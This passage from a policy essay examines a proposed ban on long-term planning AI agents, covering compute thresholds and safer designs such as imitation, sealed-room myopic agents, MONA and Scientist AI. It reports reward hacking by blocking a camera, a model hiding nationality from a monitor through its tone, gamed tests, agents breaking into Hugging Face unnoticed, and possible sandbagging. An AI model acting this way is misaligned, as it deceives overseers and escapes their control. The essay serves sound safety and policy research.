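Forecasts can also stand in for distant results. Yao and colleagues predict an agent's final reward from the early part of its work. In training experiments, their method did 1.9 percentage points better than one that ran every task to the end, and it used 52.7% fewer tokens. A shop's owners could similarly reward their agent each evening with a forecast of profit over the next five years. The agent would never wait more than a day for its reward, but would favour plans that seemed likely to bring profit years later. It would have less reason to protect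 its future rewards, because only that evening's forecast would count. It therefore fits the definition of an LTPA better than it fits Cohen's argument about seizing reward.

Even without simulators or forecasts, an agent may plan further ahead in use than it did in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks lasting up to four hours, and a customer then gives it a ten-day job. The model may have learned to do whatever helps over the next few hours, or to finish the job however long it takes. Both habits would have earned the same reward in training.

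If an agent was trained only on four-hour tasks, officials could test whether it plans further ahead by letting it spend six hours building a tool that saves two hours on each remaining day of a longer project. Building the tool could never save time within a four-hour task, so an agent that builds it is weighing consequences further away than any its training rewarded. Officials who must decide before the agent is trained couldn't run this test on it, but they could use tests on earlier models as a guide.

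### Planning that nobody designed

A system may also learn to plan over long horizons without its developer intending it. Suppose the shop trains an agent to answer customers' messages and rewards it according to how much each customer spends over the following year. The agent might learn to recommend cheap, reliable goods at first and expensive ones once customers trust it, because this earns the most reward. If officials judge design by what the training rewards, this agent is an LTPA even though its developer never asked for a long-term sales strategy.

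A text predictor is harder to classify. Its training doesn't reward distant results, but it might still learn to plan internally, since planning would help it predict what human planners write. Cohen would still exempt a pure imitator, because he expects its output to be "only as competently selected as any human could select".

Which systems count depends on the wording, and Cohen's wording varied during the interview. At one point he said he wanted to stop people from building highly capable agents "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". Later he spoke of forbidding algorithms that "would produce arbitrarily competent plans" if they used enough computing power to be a possible danger. CHAI's announcement of the article refers to systems "capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods".

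A rule that covers only systems explicitly designed to plan could miss one that learns to plan without being designed to. A rule based on what a system can do would cover it, but officials can measure a system's abilities only once it exists, and an agent might hide them. Officials could use both rules, judging the design before training and testing the system's ability to plan during training. A dangerous planner could still emerge between two tests.

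### Harmless systems that the definition covers

Forestry companies use software that compares schedules for planting and felling trees over many decades and picks the one with the highest expected income. This software fits the definition of a long-term planning agent more clearly than any chatbot does, and it would be illegal without the capability threshold. It falls below that threshold because its model of the world contains little besides trees, costs and prices, and it only produces a schedule.

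The definition doesn't depend on an agent's goal, so it covers a very capable agent that would always leave people in charge as well as one that would seize control. Cohen replies that governments can't safely wait for researchers to draw a tighter boundary.

This reply is good where nobody can tell which capable agents are safe, but it doesn't excuse unclear wording. Legislators can decide without new science whether a month is a long horizon, whether a team of agents counts as one system, and whether planning done during training counts. If they don't, courts may have to decide after a company has spent billions of dollars on training.

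### Whether leading agents qualify

Leading models can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites a March estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and found that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the update shows that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

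Companies' records of their own work show shorter tasks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Success varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

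*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that software can mark. From METR's measurements and another index of ability, Naam estimates that the best model at the start of September could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the length he finds in OpenAI's data on real work and 177 times the length in Google's. These ratios imply real-work tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

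All these figures measure tasks by how long people take, so they don't establish how long the agents run unaided or how far ahead they plan. They show that developers now use agents for work that would take a person hours or sometimes days. Together with the published training methods, they suggest that leading coding and research agents meet every part of the definition except perhaps the long horizon.

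Some of these agents would probably already qualify as long-term planning agents (LTPAs) if a legislature counted a day as a long horizon, but the published training methods would not be enough to qualify them if it chose a month. A company that puts one of these models in charge of a project lasting several months, with a program to keep it on course, may already have built a system that meets every criterion for an LTPA except the capability threshold.

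Cohen suggested in his March talk that AI companies may be moving towards the kind of agent he worries about. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, gives some support to this. Research projects often last months, and a good researcher chooses early experiments for what they will make possible later. If OpenAI trains a system to do this well, it will be hard to argue that it is not a long-term planning agent.

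## How capable is too capable

Forestry software that schedules tree harvests over decades and an automated researcher that plans a year of experiments could both meet the definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA). Cohen and his co-authors want to prohibit only the agents that might be able to escape human control, so their rule also needs a capability threshold.

To set the threshold, regulators would list the capabilities that make an agent dangerous, then estimate the resources a developer needs to produce them. Under the *Science* article's definition, quoted by Osogami, a system is "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources for it to "potentially exhibit" the listed capabilities. Building a long-term planning agent with that level of resources would be illegal even if the agent turned out to be weak.

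Suppose officials list the ability to break into well-defended computer networks as a dangerous capability. The smallest model known to have done this took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A model trained with fewer operations could probably do it too, so the officials set the limit at 10^25. They then turn down a company that wants to train a planning agent with 3 × 10^25 operations, although nobody knows whether that agent could break into such a network.

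Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that officials should estimate the "training regime" as well as the resources. The same 10^25 operations would produce a very different agent if the developer used them for reinforcement learning in simulated businesses instead of for predicting text.

Officials use the amount of computing that goes into training as a proxy for capability because they have to decide before training, when there is no agent to test. The developer knows that amount roughly in advance. A finished agent might also hide what it can do, but it cannot hide how much computing was used to train it.

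Training compute has predicted the ability of language models fairly well. Osogami attributes this to their common design, since most differ mainly in size and in how much text they learn from. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

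A compute limit also assumes, as Osogami spells out, that slightly more compute makes an agent only slightly more dangerous. If long use of models trained with 10^24 operations has revealed nothing alarming, officials might accept models trained with up to 10^25. That would be a mistake if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between the two, or if the smaller models had behaved well only because they had no chance of escaping.

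### Choosing a number

Cohen and his co-authors named no limit, and Cohen's own figures of 10 to the "20 something" or "30 something" operations were guesses. The right limit also depends on how sure officials want to be that an LTPA won't escape. Cohen would forbid one with enough compute that "you can't rule out the possibility" that it could. Read literally, this would forbid almost everything, so legislators would have to say what chance of escape they will accept.

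Suppose experts' best guess is that the first LTPA able to escape will take 10^28 operations to train, and they are about two-thirds sure that the true figure is within a factor of 32 of that. (The table treats the exponent as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5.)

| Accepted chance that a dangerous agent needs less than the limit | Limit | Limit if research halves the standard deviation |
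| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^25 |

Given the same expert advice, cautious officials would set the limit about 500 times lower than relaxed ones. Better research would let the cautious officials raise their limit about 200-fold, even if the best guess stayed at 10^28. Companies that found the limit too strict would therefore have a good reason to pay for that research.

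Officials would also have to decide whether one listed capability is enough to trigger a ban. Taking over infrastructure probably requires several at once, such as breaking into networks, getting money, persuading people and keeping copies of the agent running. If hacking takes 10^25 operations and the hardest of the others takes 10^28, a rule triggered by any one of them sets the limit a thousand times lower than a rule that requires them all. The lower limit protects people if the hardest capability turns out to need less compute than expected, but it also bans many more agents that are useful.

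### The European and American limits

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as documenting the model, but may still build and sell it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was closer to the two-step test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by dangerous tasks the model could do well, or could do well after easy modification. The order gave three examples:

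- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. The separate threshold for biology made sense because the danger from a given amount of computing depends on what the model learns.

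Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A month earlier, President Trump had rescinded the executive order that set this reporting threshold.

Osogami calls thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary and says they lack scientific grounding. An arbitrary threshold does limited harm when a company above it only has to file documents. Under the LTPA proposal, the threshold would determine whether the company could build the agent at all.

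### Ability that comes from inference

Osogami's main criticism is that an agent can get much of its planning ability from inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works. In a tree search, for example, the agent considers several first steps, then several steps that could follow each, and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. With more compute, the same agent can examine more branches or look further ahead.

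Suppose each tenfold increase in inference compute improves an agent's plans as much as tripling its training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations and given 1,000 times the usual inference compute would then plan as well as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 operations. A training limit of 10^26 operations would apply to the second model but not the first.

OpenAI's records give this criticism some support. In November 2026 the company published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict unfamiliar text before any reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored much the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A training limit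 could count the later training, but it would miss the extra computation that reasoning models use on each answer. Bengio and colleagues found that this extra computation brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, although bigger initial training runs were still helping.

Osogami argues that limiting inference compute as well as training compute would not be enough. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task, the model and the search method. Some developers also design models to make inference more efficient, so the same number of operations doesn't always produce the same amount of planning.

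Many copies of an agent can also work on the same problem in parallel, perhaps for owners who don't know about each other. Because each search is partly random, additional runs make it more likely that one will find an excellent solution, or a loophole with catastrophic results. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a loophole, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, even if every run stays within its limit.

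It isn't always clear where a run begins and ends. When one agent uses results that another has stored, the computation that produced them isn't counted in the first agent's total.

Osogami's remaining reason is that agents may keep learning. Once an agent has retrained itself on the results of a search that used a lot of compute, it needs little inference compute to do the same thing again. A law could partly address this by counting the search as training compute. Adding up runs by separate owners would be harder, since no single company would have all the records.

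Osogami would still use training compute as one part of regulation, and accepts that nobody yet has a better measure for existential risks. As an alternative, Osogami proposes limiting how long an agent may act without a person involved.

### How a fixed limit wears away

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*. They modelled the score as rising with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

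*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training method. Researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

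The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results for the yearly gain range from nothing to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
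| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The threefold rate is an older estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper also reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If efficiency also rose sixfold each year, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to about $1.6 million in two years, and many more organisations could afford one.

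Developers who stay just under a fixed compute limit would still build stronger models over time. Ho and colleagues expect the capability score to rise by about 0.3 a year at constant compute. By their formula for converting scores into task length, the tasks these models could complete would roughly triple in length each year.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The American limit of 2023 would therefore not have covered most 2026 models from one of the leading developers.

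The compute threshold might still have covered the strongest models. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more compute than the threshold. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

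Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a training-compute limit of 10^26 FLOPs can, on its own, miss capable models (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He says that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic has proposed a limit of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

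David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a 10^25 FLOP cutoff a few days earlier. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it was about a hundredth of the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers. Anthropic's disclosure weakens his claim about leading models, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. The burden on smaller developers is a stronger objection to a reporting rule, which covers every developer above the cutoff, than to a ban on LTPAs, which would leave a small company free to train a chatbot.

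Efficiency may soon improve faster, because AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In November the company determined that it had met this threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and said that it had not observed such a doubling in current models. Like the regulators in the *Science* proposal, Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of a test result. If the sixfold yearly efficiency gain came every six months instead, the 10^26 operations would fall to 7.7 × 10^22 in two years.

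### The listed capabilities in 2026

Cohen and his co-authors did not think any system in 2024 was dangerously capable. The three examples in Biden's order can be used to check whether that is still true, although the order also covered people misusing AI.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That possibility is enough for a rule about what systems might "potentially" do to cover these models.

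The evidence on hacking is more direct. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

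OpenAI didn't realise at first that the intruders were its own agents, so for a while they also evaded human oversight. Whether they used deception to do this is less clear, since they openly described the tampering in their reasoning.

A regulator using the order's list would therefore find good evidence for two of the three capabilities and some evidence for the third. But Cohen wants a list that shows whether an agent could escape human control and take over infrastructure, and no system has demonstrated that ability. Breaking into a company is much easier than keeping control of its computers when people know about the intrusion and can cut the power. The authors' judgement still looks right about the danger they had in mind, but it no longer fits the capabilities a legislature would probably list.

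The choice of which capabilities to list could therefore decide whether a ban applies now or years from now. Leading coding and research agents already seem to meet the definition of an LTPA, except perhaps for the long horizon. If a legislature adopted the order's list, required only one capability from it and counted a day as a long horizon, it would probably prohibit the next generation of these agents. If it instead listed abilities closer to takeover, such as an agent's ability to keep copies of itself running while people try to shut them down, it might prohibit nothing yet.

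### Repairing the threshold

One fix is to lower the limit every year. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 10^26 in 2026 would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 in 2027, 2.8 × 10^24 in 2028 and 4.6 × 10^23 in 2029. The 2029 limit would be eight times too strict if efficiency improved only threefold a year, and about 37 times too lax if it improved twentyfold.

Past rates of progress may not be a reliable guide for these cuts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which it attributes to reasoning models. Officials could instead reset the limit using new measurements. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration usually caught a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed. An alarm would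 therefore justify a closer look, but the method is too unreliable to change the law automatically.

A falling limit would also become harder to enforce. After about five years at the sixfold rate, it would reach 10^22 operations, which a single high-end AI chip could perform in roughly a year. Tying the limit to the largest training run so far would avoid this, but the limit would then rise as companies trained bigger models. A rising limit might suit a reporting rule but makes little sense for a ban on agents that could escape.

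Officials might instead combine training and inference compute by lowering the training limit for agents that use more inference. At the exchange rate supposed earlier, an agent with 1,000 times the usual inference compute could be trained with at most 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Simply adding the two together wouldn't work, because inference would barely change the total. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion parameters that wrote ten billion tokens on a single project would use 2 × 10^21 operations. That is 50,000 times less than a training run of 10^26, yet it might make a large difference to the quality of the plan. Even with a sliding limit, the true exchange rate varies from task to task, and a developer that publishes its model cannot control how much computing other people give it.

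Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the training stage that matters most to Cohen's argument.

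Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as one of several measures. They suspect that today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a perplexity limit alone would come too late.

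They also warn that under a perplexity limit, improvements in training methods would accumulate unused. The same would happen under a fixed compute limit. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a company that broke the law and used 10^26 operations would get an agent that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations to train today.

Measured task length reflects the combined effects of training methods, reinforcement learning and inference. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in METR's measurements of task length on a logarithmic scale. Officials could therefore draw on many benchmarks instead of one set of tasks. They could measure only finished models, but they could forecast the next model's task length from its predecessors. If a company's latest model completes 12-hour tasks and task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model finished 11 months later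 should complete tasks of about 100 hours. The measurements are imprecise, though. With the margin of error METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6, the forecast would range from about 42 to 530 hours.

The most practical rule would probably use a low compute limit to decide which training runs officials examine, and measured ability to decide which ones they stop. The low limit would then do less harm to developers of weak agents, who could show that their systems fell well short of the listed capabilities. But officials would again rely on tests that a capable agent might fail on purpose.

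## What the ban would leave legal, and what it would cost

A company with enough computing power to exceed the capability threshold could still build a powerful AI system that was not a long-term planning agent (LTPA). Cohen and his co-authors have been working on candidate designs since 2019, mostly in theory. Each design removes a condition that the argument about reward seizure depends on, such as the long horizon or the pursuit of reward.

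### Systems that imitate people

An imitation learner does what it predicts a person would do. If it predicts that a shop manager would answer a complaint with a refund, it gives the refund. It doesn't rank actions by the reward they bring, so it has no incentive to seize reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an idealised imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask the person it imitates for help. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be when the imitator acts instead. The imitator quickly comes to ask for help less often.

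*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers six arguments that an advanced imitator could still cause human extinction. One, from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), is that training might produce a system with its own goals that imitates people only until it can safely stop. Another is that nobody has seen what a person would do with the power to rule everyone else, so the imitator has no good example to follow. But an imitator of ordinary people is unlikely to gain that power unless a great many fast copies work together.

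Bengio is more wary of imitation because he suspects that models pick up self-preservation from human writing. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he compared training models to imitate people with training an actor. Both men could be right, since an imitator might resist being switched off, as a person would, but with no more than a person's skill.

That limit on skill is also the design's main drawback. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. It suggests predicting people who don't exist yet, such as a better researcher than any alive today. Even this could not exceed what some conceivable human could do. Cohen proposes having imitators supervise other imitators, which he told the Center for AI Policy would be "kind of an organization of humans".

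### An agent in a sealed room

A myopic agent pursues reward, but only within a short period. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

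Suppose the shop's owner goes into the room, questions the agent about next year's strategy for an hour, scores its answers and leaves. The agent might work out exactly how to use her to take over the payment software, but she couldn't do anything outside until after it had received all the rewards it is designed to pursue. The design therefore removes the long horizon, along with any route to control while the agent can still earn those rewards.

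The agent also has to believe this. As with the camera hypothesis, it might suspect that its reward is whatever number a memory cell in the computer holds, and that a person it had tricked could alter the cell after leaving. To discourage this suspicion, the designers penalise hypotheses that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. Simulating a room should take less memory than simulating a room and a changing world outside, so the agent should come to favour hypotheses in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

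Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty, such an agent will probably end up with no goals outside the room. The proof assumes that the dangerous hypotheses need more memory. Their evidence for this is indirect. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard of RL tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also gives no estimate of how long the agent takes to become safe.

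In theory, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses some of its early actions. The designers expect it to do far better, perhaps proposing groundbreaking cancer research from data the operator supplies. But nobody could run it, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. It would also earn its reward by convincing the operator, who may not notice that an answer is wrong. The designers don't consider this dangerous because the operator can later ask for the best argument against the answer, though that works only if someone finds the mistake before acting on it.

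Cohen thinks people could build a practical version, but he concedes that it couldn't exchange information with the economy at high frequency. For example, it couldn't adjust prices every minute, because a person would have to carry each new price out of a room.

### Rewarding steps that look sensible

Google DeepMind has tested a kind of myopic agent that doesn't need a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In its basic form, training reinforces each action only according to that action's own score:

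score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer approves actions that look likely to help later. Ordinary RL would instead add the rewards the agent later received. Under MONA, an agent that blocks a camera today gets no credit for the extra reward this brings tomorrow, so the agent gains from blocking it only if the overseer approves. Like the sealed room, the method works by shortening the horizon.

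The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

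In another setting, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write tests so easy that a bad program could pass them. The MONA model earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate tests.

The last setting resembles Cohen's magic box. On a small grid, an agent has to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can push in two blocks and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its results for ordinary RL and ideal approval, shown below, from DeepMind's published data. It then replaces the ideal approval with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

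| Training | Cheated by blocking the camera | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval didn't cheat, but it usually didn't do the task either. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, so it may have needed more training. Any real overseer would be closer to the learned version than to the ideal one.

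MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the loan model went back to using nationality. They warn that a prediction market could have the same effect. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. If the overseer waits for the real results before approving, MONA becomes ordinary RL.

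In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviewed Lindner, one of MONA's developers, and described the kind of overseer most likely to go wrong. Suppose an agent proposes a new corporate structure that will be profitable only because it allows shady dealing. An overseer who can't foresee the profits has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both the profits and the dealing will reject it. The danger is an overseer who foresees the profits but not how the agent will make them. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it less likely than the other two cases.

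MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. Its developers don't recommend it for today's systems, whose misbehaviour people can probably still detect and correct.

The ban might not even leave MONA legal. An agent rewarded for steps towards a goal five years away comes close to the definition of an LTPA, as does the shop agent rewarded each evening with a profit forecast. Legislators who wanted to permit such agents would have to write an exemption specifying how developers may produce the approval used as a reward.

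### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that keeps the long horizon but handles uncertainty differently. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses.

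Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.7 per step for 1,000 steps and thinks the box and camera hypotheses are equally likely. It can test them by giving up one step's reward, and if the camera hypothesis is true, it can seize the camera at once without risk.

| Plan | Total reward if the box hypothesis is true | Total reward if the camera hypothesis is true | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
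| Keep working | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Test, then seize the camera if it pays | 699.3 | 999 | about 849 | 699.3 |

An ordinary agent runs the test because it expects to gain about 149, but the pessimistic agent refuses because the test wastes 0.7 in the worst case. This refusal violates the assumption that the agent gathers information whenever it expects a net benefit. If the probability of the box hypothesis fell below 5%, however, the pessimistic agent could drop that hypothesis and plan for the camera alone.

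An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so a human mentor sometimes acts for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, for a broad class of events that have never happened, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will very probably not be the first to cause one, even if the designers haven't listed the disasters they fear.

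However, the theorem applies to discoveries as well as disasters. An agent cautious enough to avoid a new kind of accident might also avoid a new kind of medical treatment until its mentor had tried it. The exact method also takes far too much computation to use. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

### Staying close to what a person would do

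Developers already use a looser restraint on chatbots. During reinforcement learning, they penalise a model for departing from the text predictor it started as. They measure the departure by KL divergence, which is roughly the amount of evidence, in nats, that the model's behaviour came from the trained model rather than the original predictor. An allowance of 10 nats lets the model settle on behaviour that the predictor would have produced about once in 22,000 attempts.

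Requiring an agent to behave much as people do leaves its incentive to seize reward in place but tries to stop it from acting on that incentive. If people would never seize reward, the agent shouldn't either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail with an advanced agent. The agent has to stay close to a *prediction* of what people would do, and a careful predictor can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen.

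Suppose the predictor has a good hypothesis about how the shop's manager behaves. Under a rival hypothesis, the manager will behave the same way until the shop first sells a million dollars' worth of goods in a day, and will then do whatever maximises reward. Both hypotheses fit everything the manager has done so far. If the rival takes 20 more bits to write as a computer program, a predictor that favours simple hypotheses gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent with an allowance of 14 nats could therefore wait for the first million-dollar day and maximise reward from then on.

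More data about the manager would hardly help, because the two hypotheses make different predictions only after an event that hasn't happened yet. The simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complicated over time, but extremely slowly.

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The open language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the predictor that the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher's reward was a score for how positive each reply sounded. The teacher was allowed 20 nats of divergence from the predictor over a whole conversation, and it used much of this early on by switching to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. When GPT-3.5 compared these conversations with ones in which Mixtral played the teacher without this training,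 it rated the latter better 89% of the time.

The experiment shows that a fairly tight allowance can still permit simple behaviour that a human teacher would be unlikely to show. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, though, and the researchers say their models were too weak to test the theory directly.

Their remedy is to make the predictor pessimistic, so that it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person assigns. If one plausible hypothesis gives no chance of the manager emptying the company's bank account, that action gets a probability of zero, and no allowance is large enough to permit it. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder becomes the probability that the agent asks a person for help. They prove that an agent held close to this predictor is very probably at least as close to the real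 person. Nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version. Cohen and colleagues hope it would achieve "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and have no roadmap to anything better.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that doesn't act as an agent. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would form hypotheses about how the world works and answer questions with probabilities. It would treat human statements as evidence to explain. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the system would record only that the applicant said so, and might infer that the applicant wanted the job.

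Bengio wants to use the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail on less trustworthy agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high. An agent couldn't get this guard to cooperate by offering it a share of the reward, as Cohen expects agents could with guards trained by reinforcement learning.

The acceptable risk per action would have to be very low. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guard allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the permitted risks could add up to nearly 1% a day. The guard would also need to predict the effects of plans made by an agent that may be better at planning than any person. A program that used a Scientist AI's answers to choose among five-year plans would still be an LTPA.

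Bengio said in April 2025 that it was "not obvious" that anyone could build such a system. His organisation, LawZero, is trying to build one, with Cohen as a scientific adviser. In September 2026, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The money makes a serious attempt possible, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would match the agents it is supposed to guard.

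### The price in capability

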